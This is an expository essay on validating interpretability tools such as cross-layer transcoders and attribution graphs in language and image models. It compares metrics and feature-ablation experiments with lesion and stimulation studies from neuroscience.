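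Ameisen and colleagues report a normalized error of about 11.5% for their largest CLT on the 18-layer model, with an average of 88 features active per token. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, a CLT with three times as many features had an error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active per token.

Averaging reconstruction error over layers hides large differences between them. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs on an open Qwen model with 36 layers. When they allowed the same number of active features in every layer, the error was 5–12% in the first few layers, above 40% in layers 15 to 19 and below 4% in the last. Chatzoudis and colleagues found a similar pattern in CLIP, where reconstruction was nearly perfect at both ends of the network and worst in between. This is a problem for circuit diagrams because transcoders reconstruct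 worst in the middle layers, where more abstract features are common. These features link early-layer features, which tend to respond to particular words, to late-layer features, which tend to promote particular words.

The error also depends on how closely the test text resembles the training text. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malicious software disguised by misspelling and erratic capitals. Almost every graph node on the disguised words was an error node, so they could not trace the source of the model's refusal. *DifFRACT* reports a milder form of the problem within a single task. An image generator turns noise into a picture over several steps, and the activity entering an MLP changes from step to step. Transcoders for the text side of the network had twice the error, or needed several times as many active features, unless they also received the step number.

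Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, offer a geometric explanation. On any one kind of text, a layer's activity concentrates in relatively few directions. Let $\Pi_{new}$ be the projection onto the $r$ strongest directions for the new text, and $\Pi_{dec}$ the projection onto the $r$ strongest directions of the transcoder's decoder. Their mismatch is

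$$\Delta = \|\Pi_{new} - \Pi_{dec}\|_F.$$

Lim and colleagues prove that projecting the new activity onto the decoder's directions loses at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\Delta^2$ more than projecting it onto the best $r$ directions, where $\gamma$ measures how clearly the $r$ strongest directions stand out from the rest. If they stand out at all, any mismatch between them and the decoder's directions increases the loss.

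Lim and colleagues' remedy rotates the decoder towards the new directions and refits it, but leaves the encoder unchanged, so the same features fire as strongly as before. On tests that ablate features, it did as well as or better than full retraining on the new text. They call $\Delta$ the "faithfulness gap", but their theorems connect it only to how much activity the projection loses. A feature with a rotated decoder also writes something different from what it wrote when a researcher labelled it, so its label in a diagram may no longer be accurate. They acknowledge that the feature's meaning and effects may change.

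### Completeness and replacement scores

Two other scores measure how much of an attribution graph runs through features. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) also uses them.

Both use the rescaled edges from pruning. For every node that has inputs, let $\varepsilon_v$ be the share of its input that comes from error nodes and $w_v$ its influence on the output, with the output itself given weight 1. Then

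$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v w_v(1-\varepsilon_v)}{\sum_v w_v}, \qquad \text{replacement} = \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{tokens}} B_{out,u},$$

where $B_{out,u}$ is the total influence of input token $u$ on the output along all paths. Error nodes have no inputs, so all influence on the output starts either at a token or at an error node. The replacement score is the share that starts at a token.

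In the small "Paris" graph from earlier, with feature C as the output, error nodes supply none of A's input, one sixth of B's and one twelfth of C's. A, B and C have influences of 0.67, 0.75 and 1 on the output, so completeness is 0.91. C gets one twelfth of its input directly from an error node and three quarters from B, and one sixth of B's contribution also traces back to error. In total, 0.21 of C's input originates in error nodes, so the replacement score is 0.79.

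The replacement score is lower than completeness because errors accumulate along a path. If a tenth of the input at every step comes from error nodes, completeness is 0.9, but only $0.9^5$, or about 0.59, of the influence remains after five steps.

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for graphs of the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The CLT graph has a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph from per-layer transcoders has almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37. The CLT may have the higher replacement score largely because its paths are shorter. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Raising each completeness score to the power of its path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the replacement scores, though this calculation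 is rough because the scores and path lengths come from different prompts. If the original model does go through the steps that the CLT skips, a graph can have a higher replacement score and still be less faithful.

Ameisen and colleagues found that switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) improved the scores across their 260 evaluation prompts more than any other change of method. Adding features also helped, with diminishing returns. Zhuo and colleagues give averages for four CLTs that have equally large dictionaries but limit the number of active features in different ways.

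| Limit on active features | Active per token | Reconstruction error | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty during training (JumpReLU) | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| One total per training batch | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| One total per token, shared among layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The CLT with the worst reconstruction has the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more routes through the graph. The averages also cover only 100 passages on which the original model was right but gave the answer a probability below about 82%, and on which the answer was a rare token that had not appeared earlier in the passage.

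The scores fall again when researchers prune a graph for reading, because the removed nodes then count as errors. On one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' graph had a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with the 55 nodes left after default pruning. They chose not to score the hand-drawn supernode diagrams, which are what most readers see, because these deliberately omit parts that are necessary but uninteresting.

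### Better predictions from worse reconstructions

It seems natural that a transcoder with lower reconstruction error would predict the original's outputs better. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a case where the two come apart. Instead of training new features, they kept only the most active of an MLP's own neurons, around 50 per token, and set the rest to zero. To compare outputs they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

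$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the original and the replacement give to token $i$. It is zero when all the probabilities match, so it is more demanding than agreement on the top token.

In Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons alone had high divergence and a reconstruction error above 1, which is worse than always giving the average. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one linear map per layer to correct the pruned output. This brought the divergence below that of transcoders, but the reconstruction error remained substantially higher than theirs. Further correction terms reduced the reconstruction error without improving the predictions. The advantage over transcoders in prediction also appeared in other models.

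Reconstruction error gives most weight to the largest parts of an output, but the rest of the network may depend on a small part. Suppose an MLP outputs the pair (10, 1) and later layers use only the second number. Reconstructing the pair as (10, 0) gives an error of about 1% of the squared length but removes the only number those layers use, while reconstructing it as (5, 1) gives an error of about 25% and doesn't affect them.

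The comparison is not quite even, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear maps partly to reduce the divergence itself, whereas standard transcoders are trained only to reconstruct activity with few features. Some of the neurons' advantage may therefore come from training on the test measure. Even so, reconstruction error is an unreliable measure of how well a replacement matches the original's behaviour, since a replacement can get closer to that behaviour while staying further from the original's activations, and some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the output. Replacement scores rank the methods differently again. With 10 to 100 active features, Google's public Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than pruned neurons on 30 prompts, but another type of transcoder did not.

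Better prediction does not show that the pruned neurons form the right diagram either. They have the advantage of being parts of the original network, which prediction scores cannot measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparisons of Jacobians and of repeated training runs bear more directly on that advantage.

### Different circuits, the same rhythm

Neuroscientists have long built models that predict recordings from the brain. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) trained a network to recognize objects, then used weighted combinations of its units to predict the activity of neurons in monkeys. In the inferior temporal cortex, an area important for recognizing objects, the network's top layer accounted for about half of the variation that any model could explain, even though the network itself had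 not been trained on neural data.

Later work showed that such a success is weak evidence for any particular model. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) compared nine networks of different designs with human brain scans. After training and fitting, all nine predicted the scans equally well. Untrained versions did worse, so the comparison distinguished networks that had learned to recognize objects from those that had not, but it did not distinguish among the nine trained networks.

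*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score is therefore more informative when a random dictionary of the same size scores badly on the same evaluation.

A model can reproduce a circuit's output without matching its internal properties. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) showed this by simulating the small circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm, which moves part of the stomach in lobsters and crabs. In this rhythm, three types of cell fire in a fixed, repeating order. The study simulated more than 20 million versions of the circuit with different cell properties and connection strengths, and compared their rhythms with recordings from real lobsters. About 450,000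 versions, or some 2%, fell within the biological range. Some of these had nearly indistinguishable rhythms but widely different cell properties and connection strengths.

Matching the activity of every layer, as well as the output, does not guarantee that a CLT shares the original's mechanism. The pyloric rhythm consists of the activity of all three types of cell, and the simulated circuits matched in when each cell fired but differed in what made it fire. Ameisen and colleagues hope that matching every layer on a broad range of text keeps the replacement close to the original's mechanism. The breadth of the text is the better reason for hope, because Prinz and colleagues compared their circuits on one rhythm under one set of conditions, while a CLT must fit millions of passages. Fitting so much text rules out many wrong candidates, but nobody knows how many remain, and even networks with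 identical outputs on every possible input can compute them differently.

A poor match can rule out some claims. If a transcoder misses 40% of the variance in a layer, its features do not fully account for what that layer does. If most of the influence on an answer starts at error nodes, the graph does not explain the answer. A wrong token from the full replacement model is harder to interpret, because one bad reconstruction can change the output even when the path in the graph is correct.

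A good match can support only the first of the seven requirements, correlation, and only if the features also fire on the right inputs. The other six require a disturbance or an independent method. A physiologist would tell apart two pyloric circuits with the same rhythm by blocking a connection and seeing whether the rhythm changed in only one of them. The corresponding step for a language model is to switch off a feature's contribution in the original network.

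## Inhibiting features: the counterpart of a lesion

Researchers can switch off part of a network to test whether the network relies on it. Neuroscientists have run the same kind of test on brains since the nineteenth century, and their results show that a deficit can be as misleading as the lack of one.

### What silencing has shown in brains

A brain region's activity can closely track a behaviour that does not depend on it. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) studied monkeys that judged the direction of a moving pattern and answered by looking at one of two targets. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to motion. In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), firing ramps up or down as the monkey watches, and it changes faster when the motion is stronger, as one would expect of cells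 that add up evidence. The researchers measured how well a neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus stayed the same. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, MT neurons averaged 0.54 and LIP neurons 0.70.

Katz and colleagues then silenced MT and LIP separately with the drug muscimol and confirmed with electrodes that the neurons had gone quiet. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to direction by 68.5%. Although LIP looks from these recordings like the place where the decision is made, silencing it reduced sensitivity by 3.7%, statistically indistinguishable from no change. The drug had clearly affected LIP, because the monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often in another task where they were free to look at either one.

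Other areas might have taken over from LIP. Katz and colleagues found no sign of gradual compensation within or across sessions, and no clear deficit when they placed both targets on the affected side to limit help from the other hemisphere. They could not rule out compensation too fast for a drug experiment to detect. LIP may still contribute to decisions when it is intact, even though the monkeys could decide without it.

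Silencing can also cause a severe deficit in a behaviour that the silenced region does not control. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied Nif, a small region of the zebra finch brain that excites HVC, the region thought to set the timing of the bird's song. When the researchers silenced Nif with muscimol, the birds still sang, but their songs were as unstructured as the babbling of young birds. Injections slightly above Nif had no such effect. But when the researchers permanently destroyed Nif, the birds sang their old songs as soon as they resumed singing two days later, without any practice.

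To see what happened during those two days, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side in other birds while recording from HVC. The birds resumed singing after a little over an hour, but some songs were badly degraded and activity in HVC was abnormal. The songs returned to normal by the second day and the activity by the third. In a computer simulation, HVC neurons that lost their input from Nif often failed to fire, but recovered as they adjusted their excitability. Silencing Nif had temporarily disabled HVC, but HVC could produce the song without Nif once it had adjusted. In the terms introduced earlier, Nif is permissive for the song, like fuel in a car.

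Otchy and colleagues saw the same pattern in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. One rat performed badly while muscimol silenced part of its motor cortex. The researchers then destroyed motor cortex in the same rat, and ten days later it performed as well as before. An experimenter using only the drug would have concluded that motor cortex stores or executes the skill.

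A behaviour may also survive because another region holds the same information. Activity that prepares a mouse's movement recovers after researchers silence a frontal area in one hemisphere, but not after they silence it in both. In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) recorded from both hemispheres while mice remembered whether to lick left or right. After the researchers briefly silenced one side, the mice chose correctly on 77.3% of trials, compared with 83.9% without silencing.

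Individual mice varied widely around that average. In some, each hemisphere kept its information while the other was silent, and recovery was strong. In others, silencing the left hemisphere also erased the information in the right, and the information did not return. The difference partly depended on the task, since the dominant hemisphere switched when the researchers touched the whiskers on the other side. A duplicate protects a behaviour only if the disturbance does not spread to it, so researchers need to silence two suspected duplicates separately and together while recording from both.

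### Switching off a feature in the original model

A feature exists only in the transcoder, but the vector it writes can be subtracted from the original model's activity. Ameisen and colleagues do this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its attention patterns and MLP outputs. Use the transcoder's encoders to find which features are active and how strongly.
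2. Choose a feature, a factor $M$ by which to multiply its activation, and a range of layers to disturb.
3. For every layer in the range, calculate the MLP output with the feature's contribution changed.
4. Substitute these outputs for the original ones, without letting the MLPs in the range recompute anything.
5. After the range, let the original MLPs process the changed stream, with attention patterns still fixed at their stored values. Record the later features and the output probabilities.

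For a feature $s$ that reads at layer $\ell_s$, the changed output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\,a_s\,W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}.$$

Here $y^{\ell}$ is the stored output at layer $\ell$, $a_s$ is the feature's activation, and $W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}$ is the vector the feature writes to that layer. A factor of 1 changes nothing, 0 ablates the feature, and −1 reverses its contribution. Anything the transcoder did not reconstruct remains in $y^{\ell}$.

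Freezing the MLPs within the range prevents double counting. Suppose a CLT feature contributes 4 units to layer 2's output and 2 units to layer 3's, and layer 3 of the original network produces those 2 units in response to layer 2's output. Subtracting the 4 units at layer 2 then makes layer 3 lose its 2 units. Also subtracting the feature's layer-3 contribution would make layer 3 lose 4 units instead of 2. Constrained patching avoids this by subtracting 2 units from layer 3's stored output without recomputing it.

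But the range also blocks real consequences. If it covers layers 1 to 5, a feature in layer 3 may change, but the stored outputs at layers 4 and 5 overwrite some or all of the effects of that change. Extending the range to the last layer would fix every MLP output in advance and leave nothing to test. Ameisen and colleagues also describe iterative patching, which recomputes the features inside the range. This captures the knock-on effects, but it calculates them with the transcoder, whose errors accumulate, so it is a weaker test of the original network.

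Even in constrained patching, the researcher measures the later features through the transcoder's encoders, so only the output probabilities come entirely from the original model.

### Disrupting 36 + 59

The attribution graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku has several parallel paths. In one, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a lookup-table feature for that pair, which feeds features for sums ending in 5. Other paths carry the approximate size of the two numbers and lead to features such as one for sums near 92. The final digit and the approximate size together identify the answer as 95.

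Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each supernode's activity by −1. Inhibiting the final-digit features of either number suppressed the whole final-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. Inhibiting the features for approximate size had the opposite effect. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. It is good evidence against general damage, which would probably have affected both paths.

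The model confidently answered 98 with the "ends in 6" features suppressed, and it answered 91 when "ends in 9" was suppressed instead. Both answers kept the correct tens digit, so it seems safe to conclude that losing either final digit left the model with an answer of about the right size. The 98 could suggest that the model had added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but by the same reasoning the second answer should have been 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such "numerology". Suppressing the lookup-table feature spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers.

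These results fit both accounts of addition described earlier, the lookup table and the helix. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the trigonometric method also computes the final digit and other properties of the sum separately before combining them. Both accounts therefore predict that one property can be damaged while another is spared.

The test described earlier, damaging one table entry and checking whether the model still gets other sums right, would be more informative, but constrained patching can't do it by multiplying activations. The feature for 6 and 9 is inactive on 32 + 41, and multiplying zero by any factor gives zero, so the answer wouldn't change whatever mechanism the original model used. An informative version would damage something present in the original model on every sum, such as a direction in its residual stream, and check which answers change.

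### Ablating every feature on twenty prompts

To test graphs more broadly than case studies of hand-picked features do, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time and with a factor of 0. They measured how far each ablation shifted the output probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and compared three predictors of that shift: the feature's activation, its direct edge to the output, and its total influence along all paths in the graph.

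Total influence predicted the shift best, followed by the direct edge and then activation. As in LIP, strong activity was the poorest guide to causal importance. The advantage of total influence over the direct edge matters more, because it suggests that the graph's intermediate steps carry real information about the original model.

To test how one feature affects another, the researchers applied a disturbance from the source feature's own layer through two layers above it, and recorded how much each later feature changed as a fraction of its original activation. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph averaged 0.72. This correlation compares the ranks of the two sets of numbers, with 1 for identical order and 0 for no relation. In example plots, few pairs of features had a large predicted influence but no effect, or a large effect but no predicted influence.

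A correlation of 0.72 is substantial, but the graph could still be seriously wrong. If it gives three features influences of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and ablation changes them by 5%, 2% and 1%, the rank correlation is perfect, so a high score is weak evidence that the graph gets the size of effects right. The score doesn't measure their direction either. The influence calculation takes absolute values, so Ameisen and colleagues also took the absolute value of each measured change. If a feature inhibits another in the original network but excites it in the graph, the result could therefore still count as a success.

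They acknowledge that the range of layers was arbitrary, but they applied one rule to every feature, so nobody could pick the range that gave the best result. They also report that predictions become much less accurate many layers downstream.

### Effects that the arithmetic guarantees

Part of the agreement would appear even if the graph were wrong about the original's mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues point out that direct effects between features are nearly certain to match, and it is easy to see why. Suppose the range extends right up to the layer where a target feature $t$ reads the stream. Inside the range, the only change to the MLP outputs is the one the researcher made. The residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry that change forward linearly, and the encoder of $t$ reads the result. Leaving normalization aside, the change in the target's input is

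$$\Delta h_t = (M-1)\,a_s\,w_{s\to t} = (M-1)\,A_{s\to t}.$$

This is the graph's edge weight multiplied by $M-1$. The experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge, without using the original MLPs.

The "Paris" graph from earlier predicts that removing feature A lowers feature C by 4 units, 1 directly and 3 through feature B. Suppose A writes only to layers 1 to 3, and the researcher ablates it there. The direct loss of 1 unit and the weakening of B's input in layer 4 are then guaranteed. So the ablation tests the other 3 units, which depend on how the original MLPs in layers 4 to 8 respond to the changed stream. C falls by 4 units if they respond as the transcoder implies, but may fall by only 1 if the original network doesn't use anything like B.

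Only these knock-on effects test mechanistic faithfulness. In the addition experiment, the effect of an input digit on the lookup-table feature may be largely guaranteed, but the later changes in the sum and the answer are informative. The correlation of 0.72 combines both kinds of effect. It would be stronger evidence of faithfulness if it held for pairs of features with no strong direct edge between them.

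### How researchers choose the disturbance

Setting a feature to zero often barely changes the output, so Ameisen and colleagues usually set features to negative values in their case studies. They suspect that the intervention captures only part of the mechanism, even when a feature plays the role shown in the graph. For example, it leaves out anything the feature writes beyond the chosen range.

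That explanation is reasonable, but negative factors make the result harder to interpret. A factor of −1 changes the stream twice as much as removing the feature would, and a factor of −5 changes it six times as much. Both also add the reverse of the feature's usual vector, although a feature's activation never falls below zero on ordinary text. A lesion has no equivalent, because a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. If the model still gives the answer at 0 but not at −1, the experiment has not shown that the feature is necessary. In the acronym example, inhibiting the feature that promotes an "A" in the right position had only a minor effect at −1 and a visible one at −5.

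The case studies also tend to inhibit whole supernodes, because a single feature often contributes only part of an effect. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Removing one such feature would leave similar features that have the same effect. Inhibiting the group avoids this problem, but it tests only the group's combined effect, and the size of that effect depends on how many features a person chose to include. In the acronym graph, one supernode contains a single feature and another contains six.

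The range of layers has to vary too, since different features in a supernode write to different layers. For each supernode, the acronym study chose the end layer that reduced the correct answer most. This makes an effect easier to see, but it also favours the hypothesis. If a study tries fifteen ranges and reports the strongest effect, it should do the same for a control group of unrelated features.

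The graph predicts how the effect should vary with the range, which is a better test than the peak alone. The features for the word "Analytics" act on the answer mostly through features in layer 13 and above. As the range is extended, the effect should therefore stop growing before layer 13, then shrink as the frozen outputs begin to block those later features. We would have no particular reason to expect that curve from an unrelated disturbance.

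Finally, Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed because the graph was built with fixed patterns and doesn't represent how they change. This makes the experiment a fair test of the graph, but it can't show what the original network would do if it ran freely. For example, the word "National" has little influence in the acronym graph, and they suspect that it matters mainly by directing attention. Inhibiting its features with attention fixed could not confirm that.

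Ameisen and colleagues mostly disturb groups of features and check whether other groups change in the expected direction, a validation they call "very coarse." Their graphs make much finer predictions, down to the effect of any feature at any layer on any other.

### Suppressing features in an image generator

In *DifFRACT*, more of the network can respond because everything outside the altered feature's MLP runs as usual, including attention. The effect therefore includes routes that constrained patching blocks. But the experiments measure effects only in the final image, and they use factors between −15 and −80, far outside the features' normal range.

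One experiment inhibited two groups of features, separately and together. For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", the graph contains concept features, which are active on the words "baseball bat", and context features, which are active on related words such as "glove". People who did not know which features had been inhibited labelled images from 16 prompts, with three random starting points for each prompt.

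| Features suppressed | Main result |
|---|---|
| Concept | The object disappeared or became something else in 45.8% of images |
| Context | The object kept its shape but lost its identity in 87.5% |
| Both | A recognizable object remained in 2.1% |

Suppressing the context features replaced or removed the object in only 6.3% of images, and suppressing the concept features removed its identity but not its shape in 27.1%. The two groups therefore have at least partly different roles. General damage to the image would not easily explain why each kind of failure was more common after suppressing one group than the other.

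Another experiment tested a prediction of no effect. The graph includes a feature that is active on the word "dog" and inhibits cat features. Reversing this feature alone should not turn a dog into a cat, because other features still represent the dog, and it produced no cats in 36 attempts. Suppressing only the dog features removed the dog in 29 of 36 images but produced only one cat. Doing both produced a cat in 36.1% of images. However, the combined test used weaker interventions than the separate tests, and no test suppressed the dog features alone at the weaker strength, so part of the difference may come from intervention strength rather than from combining the two.

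The graphs also implied that suppressing text features would have more effect in the early steps. FLUX.1 draws an image in four steps, and the share of attribution coming from the text falls from about 90% in the first step to 5% in the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from 72.2% of images when done during the first two steps, and from none when done during the last two. This supports the graphs, but a similar result could have been expected without them, because earlier research had already shown that such models rely on the text early on.

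The most useful control compared the effects of suppressing equal numbers of features. FLUX.1 tends to generate red stop signs even when prompted for white ones. *DifFRACT* suppressed a feature for red together with three others, chosen in different ways, on eight prompts of this kind with 30 starting points each.

| Three features suppressed along with red | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
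|---|---|---|
| No suppression of any feature | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| None, only the red feature | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most distinctive compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with red | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Chosen from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Suppressing four arbitrary features clearly doesn't work. But on colour, the features chosen from the graph beat features that merely tend to be active alongside red by 5.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Suppressing the graph's features did destroy fewer objects, though it failed on all 30 images of a blue strawberry, perhaps because redness is part of what makes a strawberry recognizable. Since features chosen by correlation alone did almost as well at producing the requested colour, success at changing the colour is weak evidence for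 the path drawn in the graph.

### When the rest of the network compensates

An ablation can fail to change the answer because later parts of the model make up for the loss. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. One example is the uneven compensation for disabled attention heads mentioned earlier, which Hu and colleagues take from Rushing and Nanda (2024). Because the compensation is uneven, the same head could look important on one prompt and dispensable on another, even if it did the same thing on both.

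Normalization can compensate for an ablation without any backup component. Suppose the stream at some layer is (3, 4), which has length 5. Normalization divides by that length, and the score for the answer is the sum of the two resulting numbers, 7/5 = 1.4. If an ablation removes the 3, the stream becomes (0, 4), which has length 4, so the score falls to 4/4 = 1.0. With the old divisor, it would have fallen to 4/5 = 0.8, so rescaling undoes a third of the loss. The local replacement model holds the divisor fixed and would predict the larger fall.

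Other compensation requires components to change their activity. Ameisen and colleagues mention that initially inactive features could switch on and dampen a disturbance. An attribution graph normally shows only active features, so it would not reveal this possibility.

Constrained patching prevents some of these reactions, because MLPs inside the range can't respond and attention patterns can't change. A feature may therefore appear more important in the experiment than it is when the model runs freely. Running the same ablation with attention and MLPs unfrozen would show how much difference this makes, although with a CLT it would bring back the risk of double counting. A large effect in the constrained run and a small one in the free run would suggest compensation.

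A component can contribute to a behavior even when a lesion study finds no deficit. For example, stimulating either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus makes a monkey move its eyes. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques in animals, permanent damage to one of these areas impairs eye movements only temporarily, while damage to both causes a lasting deficit. A researcher who destroyed one area at a time and tested the monkeys after they recovered would have concluded that neither area was necessary.

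Ameisen and colleagues consider strict necessity too narrow a test because attribution graphs often contain parallel paths. These paths are not always duplicates. When the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", one path runs through features for Jordan and another through features for sport. Inhibiting either path had a large effect on the answer but much less effect on the other path. The paths resemble the well-separated hemispheres in some of Chen and colleagues' mice, where damage to one largely spared the other, but neither path could fully replace the other. Inhibiting only one path and recording only the answer would not have shown this.

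An ablated language model doesn't recover over time as a brain can. HVC recovered over days, apparently because its neurons adjusted their excitability. A language model's weights stay fixed during an ablation experiment, so all compensation happens within a single pass through the network, and repeating the prompt later gives the same result. Researchers therefore can't use later recovery to tell whether a deficit was only a temporary shock to later layers, as Otchy and colleagues did with Nif.

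Researchers could train the model further with the feature removed and see whether the ability returns. But training might also build a new mechanism, much as practice can help an injured animal find another way to do a task. Otchy and colleagues avoided this problem by studying skills that their animals could not practise during recovery. Even then, recovery does not prove that the lost area played no role in the skill. Slonina and colleagues point out that other circuits may take over a role the area used to perform.

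A restored behaviour also does not mean that the circuit works as it did before. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently silenced many inhibitory neurons in the HVC of songbirds. The birds' songs were severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became very similar to the originals, but some of the activity in the song circuit remained abnormal. Researchers would likewise need to examine the internal activity of a retrained language model that gives the right answer again.

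## Activating features and running a circuit alone: stimulation and sufficiency

A component can be sufficient in one of the two senses introduced earlier, producing a behaviour when activated or producing it when run alone, without being sufficient in the other. Activating a feature for California may make a language model answer "Sacramento", but only because other features represent a request for a capital. Without them, nothing would make the California feature lead to that answer. Conversely, a complete backup path might give the right answer when run alone, although activating it more strongly would not change an answer that is already right.

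### Biasing a monkey's judgement

The classic stimulation experiment targeted MT, the motion area that Katz and colleagues later silenced. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, chose MT because more than 90% of its neurons each respond most strongly to a particular direction of motion, and neurons with similar preferred directions are grouped in columns. A weak current at one spot should therefore reach mainly neurons that respond to the same direction.

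Their monkeys watched a patch of dots, some moving together and the rest jumping at random, and then looked at one of two lights to report the direction. The researchers first measured the preferred direction of the cells around the electrode and the part of the visual field those cells covered, then matched the dots to both. On half of the trials, they sent 10-microampere pulses through the electrode, 200 times a second, for exactly as long as the dots were visible.

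The monkeys chose the cells' preferred direction more often on the stimulated trials. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, describe a shift in the whole curve relating the monkeys' choices to the strength of the motion. Adding dots that moved in the preferred direction would have had much the same effect. Moving the electrode by about a tenth of a millimetre removed the bias. Raising the current to 80 microamperes also removed it and made the monkeys worse at the task, probably because the higher current added noise and spread to cells with other preferences.

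Newsome and colleagues also had evidence from lesions and recordings in the same area. Small lesions in MT raised the proportion of dots that had to move together for the monkeys to judge their direction by a factor of three to eight, but only in the half of the visual field that the damaged side serves. The monkeys judged the orientation of stationary stripes as well as before. They point out that the lesions alone could have meant that MT merely supplies a general drive to another area that holds the direction signals. But their recordings showed that single MT neurons could distinguish directions about as well as the monkey. In one session, the neuron needed 4.4% of the dots to move together and the monkey 6.1%. Stimulation then showed that those signals influence the monkey's choices.

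### Driving a behaviour and explaining it

An electrode makes nearby cells fire in step with its pulses, whereas the sight of moving dots makes them fire at varying times and rates. Stimulation therefore shows that the rest of the brain can act on a signal from those cells, but not that the cells normally send that signal.

Cicmil and Krug review evidence that the artificial signal differs from a natural one. In one experiment, monkeys trained to detect weak currents in the primary visual cortex became worse at detecting real images in the corresponding part of the visual field. Retraining them on images restored this ability but made them worse at detecting the current. If the current had felt like ordinary seeing, practice at one task would more likely have helped with the other.

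An effect on one task may not carry over to another. In monkeys, stimulating depth-selective MT cells biased judgements of large differences in depth but not of fine ones, although some of the cells were sensitive enough to account for performance on the fine task. A researcher who knew only the cells' responses would probably have predicted an effect on both tasks.

Electrodes also cannot pick out individual cells. *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* (Papaioannou and Medini, 2022) describes optical methods that can. Researchers image a population of neurons while the animal performs a task or sees a stimulus, and note which ones respond. They then split a laser beam into smaller beams and aim one at each chosen cell. Recent systems control hundreds of cells, and activating only a few can produce a sensation that the animal reports.

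This is the closest biological counterpart to switching on chosen features, but targeting specific cells does not guarantee the intended effect. Bernard cites an experiment in which light meant to activate a class of inhibitory cells instead reduced their activity, because the surrounding network reacted.

### Swapping Texas for California

In language models, researchers can inject a feature found on another prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using Claude 3.5 Haiku and the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas excite features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses the Texas features.

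If the answer depends on the Texas step, replacing Texas with another state should change the capital the model names. Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for the same prompt, with Oakland instead of Dallas, and identified its California features. On the Dallas prompt, they then inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Other substitutions also worked, but those where the new place was not a US state needed larger injections. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for such places fit less naturally into a circuit already dealing with states.

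General damage would be very unlikely to produce the capital of the injected state, rather than some other wrong answer. Lindsey and colleagues also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to suit the results. The swap is good evidence that the original model can get from a state to its capital. It is weaker evidence about how much of the usual answer comes through that route, because the shortcut may contribute a large share when nobody has suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The example was also chosen from the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

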